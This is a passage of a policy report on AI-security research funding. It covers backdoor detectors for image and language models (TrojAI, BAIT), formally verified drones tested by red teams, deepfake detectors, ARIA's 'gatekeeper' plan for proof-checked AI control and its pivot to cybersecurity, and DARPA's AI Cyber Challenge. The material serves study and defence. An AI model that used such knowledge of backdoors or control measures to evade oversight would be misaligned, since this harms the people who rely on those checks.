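Drift probably affected GARD less than TrojAI, partly because GARD's intended user was the military. An AI company may replace its main model within months, whereas a weapon stays in service for many years. Research on an older kind of image model could therefore still be useful to the army when it is out of date for the company. A single figure for a result's relevance, like the quarter in the half-life example, makes sense only for a particular user.

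### Which results survive a change of technology

How well a result survives depends largely on what it takes for granted.

| Result | What it relies on | Usefulness for large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-analysis detector trained on image classifiers | Many labelled examples of similar models | Little without rebuilding |
| Search for a trigger patch | An input that software can adjust gradually | The idea carried over to text after a lot of work |
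| BAIT | A fixed response | High against fixed responses, doubtful against varied ones |
| TrojAI's collection of models | The kinds of model and backdoor it contains | Limited, since few are large language models |
| Hidden tests on isolated machines | A supply of suitable models to test on | High |
| Finding that clean models have natural weaknesses | Models that learn false shortcuts from data | Probably high, but less well tested |

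The hidden tests and the finding about natural weaknesses rely on few details of any particular model, so they should stay relevant longest. In an invented example, if a detector's relevance halves every two years and a testing method's halves every eight, then after four years the detector keeps 25% of its relevance and the testing method about 71%.

Funders have reason to fund short-lived results as well as long-lasting ones, because many of the most directly useful results go out of date fastest. A testing method doesn't protect anyone until somebody has a detector worth testing, and researchers probably wouldn't have found the natural weaknesses without detectors that kept raising false alarms.

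It makes more sense to plan on rebuilding a detector regularly. The Purdue-led team scored 0.91 on image classifiers in June 2020, 0.92 on question-answering models in September 2021, 0.93 on object detectors in February 2023 and 1.0 on large language models in April 2024. These scores show little drift because the team kept developing new methods as the models changed. Reese and colleagues confirm that each move to a new kind of model took the teams significant work.

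IARPA paid for that work while TrojAI was running. An agency that takes over one of the detectors gets software suited to models from 2024 or earlier, and must pay for the next rebuild itself.

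## Starting before the threat appears

An agency that waits for each new technology before building a defence will usually be behind the attackers. The obvious remedy is to start early enough to finish the research before the first attack.

This argument rests on three assumptions. The funder has to foresee the threat in enough detail to know what to build. The result has to still work when the threat arrives. And somebody has to adopt the result before the danger is obvious, because adoption can take years too.

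Funders can foresee a threat without knowing exactly when it will arrive. The NCSC's forecasts of AI-enabled cyberattacks were more accurate about the kind of attack than about the timing, and a funder who starts early enough can be wrong by a year or two and still be ready. A mistake about the kind of attack is more serious, since it may leave the funder with a good defence against the wrong one.

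At least two DARPA programs that started early are old enough to judge. One produced software that hackers struggled to break into, and the other produced tools for spotting faked images and video.

### Software with a mathematical proof

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tried to build vehicles that hackers couldn't take over remotely. Kathleen Fisher, who now runs ARIA, started it. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes three phases of 18 months each. The final flight demonstration was in February 2017, so the work must have begun around 2012.

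By then, researchers had already demonstrated the threat in the laboratory. In 2010 they plugged into a car's diagnostic port and showed that they could replace the software on every computer in the car. A year later they did the same without touching the car, in one case by hiding an attack in a song for its CD player. But the car industry's big shock came in 2015, when two hackers disabled a Jeep's transmission on a highway while a reporter was driving. The hack led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles, although Fisher and colleagues say it revealed no fundamentally new security problem.

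HACMS relied on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification and having a computer check every step of the proof. The specification is a precise statement of what the program should do. A tester might send a drone a thousand malformed messages and see that it ignores them all, but a proof can cover every message anyone could send, including the ones a tester wouldn't think of.

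Other researchers had already done some of the hardest work. An Australian team had built seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access), and proved that its code meets its specification. Xavier Leroy, at the French institute INRIA, had built CompCert, which translates programs into machine instructions, with a proof that the translation preserves their meaning. Fisher and colleagues say these two tools were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS. DARPA's early start therefore depended on even earlier basic research, which probably wasn't done to protect any particular helicopter.

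DARPA hired professional hackers as a red team and gave them six weeks with each vehicle, along with its source code and documents. One vehicle was a hobbyist quadcopter. At the start, the red team connected to it in mid-flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. The researchers then replaced about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They wrote much of the new code in a language that rules out common memory errors, and proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The red team tried for another six weeks and couldn't break in.

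The researchers then turned to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two people. In 2013 the red team had gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers. The engineers could not verify all of its software, so they used seL4 to divide its mission computer into sealed compartments. They put the code that communicates with the ground in one compartment and left the camera software in another, running on ordinary unverified Linux. The helicopter flew with seL4 on board in July 2015, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. Fisher and colleagues say these flight tests came 18 months ahead of plan.

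DARPA made the next test harder by giving the red team full control of the camera compartment, as though a first attack had already succeeded. The team could wreck the camera software, but after six weeks they hadn't got out of the compartment or disturbed the flight. In February 2017 they used rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick to attack the helicopter in the air, with a safety pilot on board. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew on safely.

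Most of these accounts come from people who ran the programme or built the software, but the tests were demanding. DARPA later invited hackers at the DEF CON conference in August 2021 to attack the quadcopter, and Gernot (2021), writing for the seL4 team, reports that they also failed to defeat its protection.

However, a proof's guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. The HACMS proofs depended on the hardware working correctly, and the software can't stop an enemy from jamming the radio. In 2011, researchers who tested C compilers with random programs reported 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in parts that its proof either didn't cover or assumed were correct.

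### Why use stayed narrow

DARPA says it has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and companies use seL4 in aircraft and connected devices. But most software still has no such proof. In Darktrace's *'A world where software vulnerabilities are the exception'*, Fisher said people know how to build software to much higher standards and are choosing not to.

The work required for the proofs explains a lot of this. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof. Designing and writing the code took two person-years, the proof took 11 more, and the team spent another nine improving its tools. At 11 person-years per 10,000 lines, a full proof of the quadcopter's 80,000 new lines would take 88 person-years. That estimate is probably too high because seL4 was unusually hard to verify, but it shows why the HACMS teams settled for weaker guarantees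 on most of the code.

Few people could do the work, also. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts worldwide. HACMS partly got round this shortage by having specialists supply the tools, after which Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter. The speed of verified software was a smaller obstacle. A standard operation in seL4 took 227 processor cycles, about 10% more than the 206 in a comparable unverified microkernel.

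Buyers and sellers also had little reason to change. A company that spends an extra year on proofs may lose customers to a competitor, and software makers have rarely had to pay for the damage their bugs cause. Fisher and colleagues hoped that the military would require proofs in its contracts. Companies would then have to learn the methods and could also use them on civilian products such as pacemakers.

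AI could reduce the human work that proofs require, because a computer checks them. If a language model writes a wrong proof, the checker rejects it and the model can try again, so an unreliable model may still be useful. If AI did 90% of the proof work on a system like seL4, people would need about 1.1 person-years for the rest, less than went into seL4's code.

In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), DARPA's Matt Turek described PROVERS, a programme that aims to let ordinary defence software developers use formal methods without a PhD. He thought machine learning might help, and raised the possibility of models that write code together with a proof that it is correct, though DARPA hadn't invested in that at the time. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme later set out to apply formal verification to AI systems themselves.

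People would still have to get the specification right. A model could write a valid proof that a program does something its users never wanted, and the checker would accept it.

Verified software also wouldn't stop every AI-enabled attack. It removes programming errors that a model might exploit, so it should become more valuable as models get better at finding them. But the automated attacks common by November 2026 mostly exploited basic security mistakes. A verified microkernel can't stop an intruder from logging in with a password that an employee has leaked, though it can limit how much of the system the intruder reaches.

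### Detecting fakes before deepfakes

DARPA's Media Forensics programme (MediFor) began before "deepfake" came to mean a realistic AI-generated or AI-altered image, video or audio recording of a person. DARPA issued its call for detectors on 29 September 2015, according to HigherGov's *Media Forensics (MediFor)* (2015), and Turek says the programme started in 2016. A Reddit user named "deepfakes" first posted his videos about two years after the call, towards the end of 2017, and the first in-depth article followed that December, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*.

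It is less clear that DARPA foresaw deepfakes. In 2014, researchers invented an important technique for generating fake images, and Turek credits David Doermann, MediFor's first manager, with seeing the problem coming. But Turek also says Photoshop was part of the motivation. Route Fifty's *DARPA wants better detection of doctored images* (2015) illustrates the threat with a doctored photograph of a 2008 Iranian missile test. DARPA's *Media Forensics* mentions both editing software and "automated manipulation algorithms". DARPA seems to have expected convincing fakes to become easy to make, without knowing quite how people would make them.

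DARPA intended MediFor for government analysts who had to decide whether to trust an image, but the first victims of deepfakes were celebrities whose faces were put on the bodies of porn performers. The people sharing these videos on forums already knew they were fake. A detector could help a website find and remove the videos, but it couldn't undo the humiliation. Later uses, such as fraud and fake statements attributed to politicians, were closer to what DARPA had expected.

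MediFor's detectors scored each image or video for integrity, so that analysts with large numbers of files could look at the most suspicious first. To test such software, DARPA had professional artists alter photographs and record every step, as *Learning Transformation-Aware Embeddings for Image Forensics* (2020) describes. DARPA passed some of the algorithms to the Pentagon's Joint AI Center (the CDAO's predecessor), which assessed and demonstrated them.

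Many detectors looked for statistical traces that editing or generating an image leaves behind. By August 2019 DARPA was warning that purely statistical methods were "quickly becoming insufficient" (Intelligence Community News, *DARPA posts SemaFor presolicitation*). Its follow-on programme, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), ran from 2020 to September 2024 and looked for mistakes in meaning, such as a caption that doesn't fit the picture. DARPA's reasoning in *Semantic Forensics* is that a forger has to get every detail right because a defender needs to find only one error. This advantage must shrink as AI makes fewer errors.

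SemaFor also tried to work out where a piece of media came from and whether somebody made it for a malicious purpose. Turek explained that if AI-generated media end up everywhere, it will still be useful to know who made an image, even if knowing that it is AI-generated isn't very useful. He said that judging malicious intent was probably the programme's hardest problem.

The two programmes produced hundreds of detection tools and methods, according to DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024). That count is little evidence of how well they work on new fakes. Independent tests of detectors in general, which don't isolate DARPA's, have been discouraging.

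*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected images, audio and video that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. Open-source detectors that had come close to a perfect ROC-AUC on older academic collections scored no higher than 0.58 on this material, little better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. The test was probably harder than everyday use, because people often submitted files that they couldn't judge themselves.

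Pirogov and Artemev (2025) made more than 500,000 new fake images for *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* and found that fewer than half of the detectors they tested scored above 0.6. Compressing an image could make a detector noticeably worse. But *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) lists ten detectors that scored between about 0.78 and 0.90 on videos from 31 AI generators. Detection isn't hopeless, but a newsroom or court would want to know which kind of test a detector had passed.

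When Chandra and colleagues retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of their collection, the detectors did better on the rest. But as with TrojAI's detectors, someone has to keep paying for the retraining.

It is hard to tell who uses DARPA's tools today. DARPA says in *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) that it has been passing them to the US government and working with industry to sell them, but it doesn't name a government user. The Digital Safety Research Institute, a non-profit research body, took over SemaFor's open competition for detecting AI-generated images. DARPA also gave the company Aptima an award to bring the technology to market, according to Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*. So a programme that began before deepfakes were famous was still looking for customers more than seven years after they appeared.

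### What an early start can and can't buy

| Assumption | HACMS | MediFor and SemaFor |
|---|---|---|
| The funder foresaw the threat | Yes, with laboratory attacks as a guide | Partly: convincing fakes, but not their main early use |
| The result kept | Well, while the proof's assumptions hold | Poorly for detectors without retraining |
| Someone adopted it before the danger was obvious | In a few specialised systems | Military assessment and demonstrations, but no named regular user |

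HACMS probably stayed useful longer because its defence didn't depend on the attacker's methods. A proof that a program never writes outside its own memory holds whether the attacker is an amateur or a frontier model. Most detectors rely on mistakes made by particular generators, and their developers are trying to remove those mistakes anyway.

Adoption was a weakness in both cases, and a still earlier start wouldn't have fixed it. Suppose the research finishes in year $R$, the danger becomes obvious in year $D$, and adoption takes $A$ years. If users wait until the danger is obvious, the protection is in place in year

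$$\max(R, D) + A.$$

Suppose research takes five years, adoption takes three, and adoption begins only when the first attack, in year 6, makes the danger obvious. A funder who starts now has the result in year 5 and protection in year 9. A funder who waits for the attack has the result in year 11 and protection in year 14. Starting now saves five years, which is a lot, but protection still arrives three years after the attack, and starting a decade sooner wouldn't shorten that gap.

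To close the gap, the funder needs a user who will act before the first attack. A military contract that requires proofs would create such a user. So would a law that made companies liable for insecure software, although a research agency can't pass one.

### The programmes nobody hears about

HACMS and MediFor are a biased sample. People remember them because the problems they worked on became important, so anyone looking for early starts will find programmes like these first. If a threat never appears, the researchers move on and journalists have no reason to write about the programme. Even GAO's 2015 sample of DARPA programmes left out the abandoned ones.

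The bias can make successful research look cheaper than it is. The HACMS project on air vehicles cost US$18m, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. If only one in ten projects of that size pays off, each success costs US$180m, including the failures. That may still be good value.

TrojAI and GARD are the closest examples here of programmes that started early and whose threats had not arrived by the last report, though either still could. The threat MediFor targeted arrived partly in a different form.

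An early programme can be worth funding even if its threat never arrives. In a hypothetical example, a threat has a 20% chance of arriving and would do £1bn of harm, and a defence would halve that harm. The defence has an expected value of 0.2 × 0.5 × £1bn = £100m, so spending £20m on it is justified, even though there is an 80% chance that the money will look wasted.

That calculation assumes that the defence stays useful and that everyone adopts it. If drift removes half its usefulness, its value falls to £50m. If there is also only a 50% chance that anyone adopts it in time, its value falls to £25m, and the £20m programme is barely worth funding. Three assumptions that each look reasonable can together make an early start a poor investment.

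The bias can also make early research look less useful than it was. When a defence deters attackers completely, there is no incident to count, and an outsider may conclude that the threat was never real. Funders could make early starts easier to judge by recording at the outset what attack they expect and by when, then publishing the outcome of every programme, including the ones they closed.

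## Redirecting a programme midway: ARIA's Safeguarded AI

ARIA came close to keeping this kind of record for Safeguarded AI, its £59m programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. It published the programme's assumptions in February 2024, and when it later redirected the programme, it said which of them had failed. In June 2025 it advertised an £18m machine-learning grant, which it cancelled before anyone received the money.

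### The gatekeeper plan

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, thought testing gave too little assurance that powerful AI was safe. Even after thousands of test questions reveal no problem, a user may phrase a request in a way that nobody tried. ARIA originally planned to deploy an AI system only after a computer had checked a proof that it would be safe across a range of situations.

One of the plan's examples was balancing an electricity grid. Human experts, helped by AI, would write a mathematical model of how the grid behaves and a specification of what counts as safe. The specification might require that the AI have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been fine if it had done nothing. One AI system would then learn to run the grid, and another would search for a proof that the first stays within that limit. A small, trusted program would check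 the proof, and the operator would switch the system on only if the proof held. ARIA called this arrangement a "gatekeeper".

In another version, the gatekeeper would check each action before the AI took it. If a check failed or took too long, a simpler backup controller would take over. In both versions, the proof is about the mathematical model and not the grid, so a mistake in the model could let a dangerous system through. ARIA therefore wanted teams of people to audit the models.

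The programme had three technical areas, each meant to answer an objection. *Scaffolding* would produce a language for writing the models and specifications, as well as software to check the proofs, because sceptics said that nobody could define real-world safety precisely. *Machine Learning* addressed the objection that systems designed to be easier to verify couldn't compete with ordinary AI. It would adapt frontier models to help write the mathematical models, find the proofs and train such systems. *Applications* would show that somebody would use one of these systems.

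ARIA (2024) announced its first call for teams, with £3.5m of funding, for Scaffolding. It wanted a convincing demonstration by the end of 2027 in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

The programme also had a much larger political ambition. If gatekeepers worked, the countries and companies building advanced AI might agree to use the most powerful systems only behind them. Using a simple game-theory model, ARIA thought such a deal was plausible if making powerful AI safe to release took less than 15 years and AI behind gatekeepers earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could earn in the meantime.

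### Stopping the machine-learning grant

ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing bids for the machine-learning grant. Its final call, which was open to everyone, asked bidders to forecast their progress over the next two years, including any improvement from general advances in AI. So ARIA was already trying to estimate how much of the work frontier models would do anyway.

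In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said he now expected many of the necessary abilities to "come online soon by default". A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable than when the programme began.

Shortly before applications closed on 1 October, Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would probably choose nobody. One of them, the chief technology officer, asked what would happen if they stopped right then. Dalrymple said it hadn't occurred to him that they could. He quickly agreed, and Ilan Gur, then the chief executive, approved the idea on a call. ARIA seems to have made the decision about two months before explaining it publicly.

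His main evidence was that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations, and the pattern held for four or five models in a row. But METR measures software tasks, and a model that writes good software may still be bad at describing a power grid mathematically, or at proving anything about the neural network that controls the grid.

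The evidence for ordinary software is more direct. ARIA cites a benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues (2025), who gave off-the-shelf language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in one programming language, 44% in a second and 27% in a third. Nora Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, gives another example in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. A team used general-purpose AI, with no special training in proofs, to rewrite a compression library found in almost every computer and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

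These results support Dalrymple's bet fairly well for software. They are much weaker evidence about machinery controlled by neural networks, which would have been a large part of the cancelled team's work.

The quality of the bids may also have mattered. ARIA had set demanding conditions for the winner and had wondered in its original plan whether strong enough candidates would apply. Dalrymple didn't say how good the likely bids looked. If the field was weak, faster AI progress was only part of the reason for choosing nobody.

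### What the option to stop is worth

Suppose a project costs £18m and would be worth £30m, but there is a 50% chance that companies' models will make it pointless before work begins. These odds and the £30m are invented. A funder who commits the money today can expect

$$0.5 \times £30\text{m} - £18\text{m} = -£3\text{m},$$

so the project isn't worth funding. A funder who can wait for a decision point pays only if the project is still needed, and can expect

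$$0.5 \times (£30\text{m} - £18\text{m}) = £6\text{m}.$$

The option to stop makes a bad project worth starting.

That assumes the funder always reads the evidence correctly. If it makes the wrong choice one time in five, whether or not the project is still needed, the expected value falls to 0.5 × 0.8 × £12m − 0.5 × 0.2 × £18m = £3m. So even a fairly error-prone decision is better than committing in advance. The example leaves out the effects of delay, though, and waiting for a decision point would be less attractive if it held up an urgently needed project.

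Redirecting the programme was easier because ARIA hadn't signed anything. A few months later there might have been a new organisation with a board, staff and other funders' money, which would have been much harder to close. ARIA also built a later decision point into its contracts for the proof software and its user interface. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes projects of 27 to 30 months, worth £14.2m in total, with a "go/no-go" decision after the first 12 months. Stopping then would still save more than half of the planned time, but the teams would already have hired people.

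Bidders bore some of the burden of ARIA's flexibility. Most had presumably written much of their long applications and looked for outside backers by the time ARIA cancelled the call. A funder that often cancels this late may get fewer good bids.

### Why ARIA turned to cybersecurity

In a new plan published in May 2026, ARIA confirmed that the £18m, about 30% of the programme's budget, would go to proof tools because AI had progressed faster than expected. Its second reason for changing course was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

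If frontier models can do the machine-learning work, ARIA can pursue its original goal for less money. But if nobody will agree to use gatekeepers, ARIA cannot achieve the larger goal, however cheap the work becomes.

The failed assumption concerned the second problem. ARIA said that AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". "Dual-use" means useful for both good and harmful purposes. The political plan depended on a gatekeeper controlling access to equally powerful AI. A grid operator can insist on a proof for its own AI, but that doesn't stop someone from downloading a different model and using it to attack the grid.

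ARIA therefore decided to focus on making society harder to attack. In his November interview, Dalrymple had suggested starting with a firewall with a mathematical proof behind it. Power grids and water systems now send data over the internet that once travelled through dedicated wires, and such a firewall could protect those connections. He pointed to DARPA's HACMS as a precedent and thought AI might make such software faster and cheaper to produce.

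He also said that feedback comes much faster in information technology. An operator would surely want a long, careful trial before letting a new AI system run part of the grid, whereas friendly hackers can attack software the week it is finished.

The May 2026 call for cybersecurity teams uses this advantage. Work runs in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and the builders then spend a week studying the results and choosing their next target with ARIA. A team working from 1 September 2026 to the end of November 2027 could fit in about eight cycles. If AI gets better at proofs during that time, the team can attempt something harder without waiting for a new programme.

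ARIA also made the application process easier and faster. Builders had to write at most five pages, and work was due to start about three and a half months after the call was published. The cancelled grant would have taken nearly six months to be signed.

However, redirecting the programme was slow. The planned start date for the cybersecurity projects was 11 months after the deadline for the cancelled grant. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, models could by then complete hacking tasks about five times as long. ARIA could stop the old plan in a few conversations, but it still had to write a new one, hold a competition and choose teams. (Some of the money for proof tools may have reached researchers sooner.)

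The May plan also renumbered the technical areas, so "Technical Area 2" means machine learning in older documents and applications in newer ones.

| Original area | What happened | Area since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Scaffolding | Wider aims and the £18m | 1: Tooling |
| 2: Machine Learning | Cancelled before any main award | — |
| 3: Applications | Cybersecurity became the first priority | 2: Applications |

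ARIA dropped its planned second funding call for projects on physical systems such as power grids, but let the existing projects finish. Nine teams had won places in that area by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. That work could still be useful to drug companies, even without the second funding round that might have turned it into a product.

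### What the new plan promises

By November 2026 ARIA had chosen eight cybersecurity projects worth £22m, although in its call it had expected to fund three to six teams of builders. The targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is still accepting proposals, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gave 31 October as one cut-off date. The programme's web pages had reported no red-team results by early December, but even a team that started on time would have finished its first cycle only in late October.

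The programme still ends in 2027. By then ARIA wants some verified software that real users can compare with what they use now, and an open-source toolkit for producing more. The toolkit should let many AI agents work on proofs in parallel and store a result as a theorem only if the checker accepts its proof. It should also help people review the specifications.

ARIA expects the most important uses to come after the programme, from researchers and companies that build on the toolkit. Much of the transition therefore depends on people ARIA doesn't fund. Under the original schedule, the new machine-learning organisation would have taken over maintenance of the software in August or September 2027. ARIA has cancelled that organisation, and the new plan lists long-term maintenance as an open question.

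### Relying on other people's models

The strongest argument for the change is that ARIA avoided paying for work that companies were likely to do anyway. A new non-profit with £18m would have had two years to recruit staff, build secure facilities and compete with much richer companies. Proof tools are a better use of public money if they become more useful each time a company releases a better model.

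But this makes the programme more dependent on those companies. The original plan also relied on frontier models, but a British organisation would have adapted them and kept the results under its own security. Ammann now invites teams to use "whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on". A company could raise its prices or withdraw a model. It could also refuse requests that look like hacking, which would be a particular problem for the red team.

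It may also be politically awkward, because several of the leading companies are American. In *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, Amin and Wichers already criticise ARIA for funding US technology companies and venture-capital projects, although their complaint isn't about Safeguarded AI.

The proof checker removes only part of the need to trust the models, because people still have to get the specifications right. The programme began partly as protection against untrustworthy AI, but it now needs AI that is at least somewhat trustworthy. ARIA acknowledges that its progress depends on how aligned and reliable AI systems turn out to be, and lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

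ARIA's attitude to secrecy has also changed. It originally planned to have the machine-learning work done in a secure environment, because it thought success would make AI easier to misuse. Dalrymple now hopes that frontier companies will train their models on the open-source proof tools. He calls this a win-win, since models that are better at proofs would make the tools more valuable. The training could also help the companies build more capable AI in general, which people who supported the programme for its original purpose might reasonably dislike.

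### Whether the timing gap closed

Both plans end in 2027, so the change didn't bring the programme's final results forward. Some usable results could come sooner, because the new teams can finish a small component in eight weeks. ARIA also shifted the programme's focus from a future in which AI might escape human control to mainly AI-enabled hacking, which is already happening.

The new work addresses only part of that threat. ARIA explicitly excludes attacks that exploit badly configured systems, trick employees or tamper with software suppliers. It estimates that the attacks the work does cover account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide, so even complete success would leave most of the current damage.

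For attacks that proofs can stop, whether the defence arrives in time depends on the product. Suppose open models match GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills in June 2027, in line with Peter Haigh's forecast. A phone component that a team finishes in January 2027 and a manufacturer installs within three months would be in place two months early. If another team finishes a firewall in November 2027 and power companies take a year to install it, it would be 17 months late despite the team's short cycles, though still worth having.

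The gap probably hasn't narrowed for the original threat. The proof tools could help someone build a gatekeeper later, and a project on containing AI agents is fairly close to the original idea. But ARIA has stopped aiming for an international agreement to put the most powerful AI behind gatekeepers, and it has no replacement plan on that scale for preventing loss of control.

So ARIA mostly replaced its goal with one it could reach sooner. That was reasonable if it was right about the politics, because a gatekeeper that the main developers refuse to use would protect very little. But the risk that led Dalrymple to propose gatekeepers remains. Another funder that returned to the idea in 2028 would have better proof tools than ARIA had in 2024, but four years less time.

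## Programmes designed to keep up with AI

When ARIA redirected Safeguarded AI, it needed most of a year to write a new plan and get new teams working. A funder might lose less time by designing its programme to allow for changes in AI.

At a proposers' day in late 2023, a briefing for teams that might bid for funding, someone asked DARPA how its programmes stay relevant when AI moves so fast. Kathleen Fisher, who then ran the office hosting the event, gave several answers, which DARPA published. One was to give research teams access to companies' models, so that the teams' work improves whenever the models do. DARPA would also watch for progress elsewhere and stop a programme that had become outmatched, though she gave no example of one it had stopped. And it tried to avoid work that companies would soon do anyway, such as building models that handle pictures as well as text.

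Another official described the "minimum viable program", an idea borrowed from start-ups. DARPA funds the smallest project that could confirm or refute a programme's central claim, and invests more if the claim holds up. This saves money on bad ideas but can delay good ones. Suppose DARPA could either run a four-year programme or test the idea for a year and then develop it for three more. If choosing teams for the development stage takes six months, testing first takes four and a half years in total. To avoid the delay, DARPA would have to start choosing those teams before it knew whether the idea worked.

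DARPA was also experimenting with ways to put research into use sooner. In a programme called Constellation, run with US Cyber Command, staff continually search the office's research for anything military cyber teams could use now. Contractors then make it robust, document it and deploy it without waiting for the original programme to end. The official said the usual pattern of years of research followed by a handover was "becoming nonsensical" in this field. Constellation could deliver the first useful result years earlier, but Cyber Command is an unusually capable user, and a hospital could hardly adopt half-finished research in the same way.

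Most of these ideas work better if DARPA can guess what companies will do next, and Fisher's forecast shows how hard that is. She thought progress in frontier models was slowing a little, partly because a chip shortage had held up GPT-5, and that this gave DARPA "a little bit of breathing space". She also thought that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, was advancing more slowly than the models behind chatbots. But in an August 2026 DARPA presentation, *Frontier AI for National Security*, Marge (2026) described model releases as accelerating. One of his examples was DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, which had learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning. Fisher was well informed and working with several of the leading companies, so other funders shouldn't expect to forecast much better.

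### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA launched the AI Cyber Challenge in 2023 at Black Hat, a security conference. Teams had two years to build systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The contest dealt with open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. A lot of critical infrastructure depends on it, and volunteers maintain much of it.

The idea came partly from a paper that tested ChatGPT on finding flaws and suggesting fixes. With no special preparation, ChatGPT was roughly as good as purpose-built tools. Its most common answer was that it needed more information, and it did better when people gave it some.

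The teams combined language models with older methods of program analysis. One of these, fuzzing, runs a program on strange inputs until one makes it crash. A crash is good evidence of a flaw, but fuzzing can miss code that only a particular input reaches. A language model can read the code, guess where a flaw might be, suggest an input to trigger it and draft a repair. The system can then rebuild the program and retry the input. If the program no longer crashes and still does its normal job, the repair is probably good. The model can therefore make many mistakes without ruining the result, as long as the system catches them. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast about the results, Fisher said specialists had at first expected the older methods to win and were surprised by how much AI added.

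Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the competitors access to their models. A team could build its system around one model, then swap in a better one later and keep most of the rest. This probably mattered a lot, because at the eight-month doubling time that AISI estimated in November 2025, the length of hacking task a model can handle grows eightfold in two years. A team stuck with its first model would have entered the final with a badly outdated one. However, DARPA didn't separate the gains due to better models from those due to the teams' own engineering, so its results don't show how much the access helped.

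For the final, in August 2025, DARPA planted 70 new flaws in copies of real programs containing 54 million lines of code. No person or model had seen the flaws before, so a system couldn't succeed by remembering a published fix. Together, the seven finalists found 54 of the flaws (77%) and repaired 43 (61%). They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs, and repaired 11 of those. Fisher said each successful task took 45 minutes and cost about $152 on average.

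These results are impressive, but the totals combine all seven systems, so anyone who downloads one should expect it to find fewer flaws. The $152 presumably covers running the systems, not the two years spent building them or the prizes, which were $4m for the winner and $3m for the runner-up. DARPA also gave no figures for false alarms or faulty repairs, which matter a great deal to whoever has to check the systems' work.

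The contest did shorten the research, taking two years rather than the three to five typical of DARPA programmes. The final also served as an independent test on hidden flaws, so testing added little time.

### What happened to the contest's tools

The teams had to release their systems as open-source software to collect their prize money, and all seven finalists did. Trail of Bits, which came second, also released a version that runs on a laptop. DARPA set aside another $1.4m to reward the finalists for using their systems on the software behind critical infrastructure. It would pay $10,000 at a time, up to $200,000 per team.

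It is unclear how much the tools are used today. The reward scheme was only starting when DARPA described it in September 2025, and neither free downloads nor payments for adoption prove that the tools have been adopted. The number of repairs that maintainers have accepted since then would be much better evidence.

Maintainers may well be the bottleneck. A system that takes 45 minutes per repair could in principle produce 224 a week, if there were enough flaws to find. A volunteer who has five hours a week and needs an hour to check each repair could check only five. DARPA planned for people to vet the repairs, and skipping this step would be reckless because a bad repair can introduce a new flaw. Even after a maintainer accepts a repair, a hospital may have to wait for the device's maker to include it in an update. Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H, the US health research agency that joined the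 contest in 2024, pointed out that hospitals use many different kinds of device that must work around the clock.

The release could also help attackers, who can download the same systems and ignore the repairs. If they use these free tools to find a flaw before its maintainer fixes it, the release will have made that software temporarily less safe.

The tools may also have become outdated quickly. DARPA started the contest because a general-purpose chatbot had roughly matched the specialised tools of 2023, and a 2026 model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber could easily match the contest's systems. But a contest system can run on a newer model, and Fisher said of the 2025 results, "that's the worst it's ever going to be".

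A fair comparison would test a 2026 model on the same programs with the same budget, once by itself and once inside a finalist's system. The programs would need new flaws, because DARPA has published the contest's challenges and a newer model may have been trained on the answers. If the model did just as well by itself, there would be little reason to maintain the contest software. If it did better inside the system, the part that tests repairs would probably stay useful longest, much as TrojAI's testing system outlasted most of its detectors.

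Anyone who uses the tools also depends on the companies behind the models, much as Safeguarded AI does. The companies' safeguards against hacking could block a program that searches for flaws all day, and a volunteer who maintains a small library may not pass the vetting for OpenAI's less restricted model. An open-weight model avoids this problem but is several months behind the leading models.

### AI Forge and its changing list of problems

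Many problems in AI security are still too vague to score, which makes them unsuitable for a contest. On 1 June, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced a programme of the same name that, instead of running a contest, publishes a list of research problems and revises it every six months.

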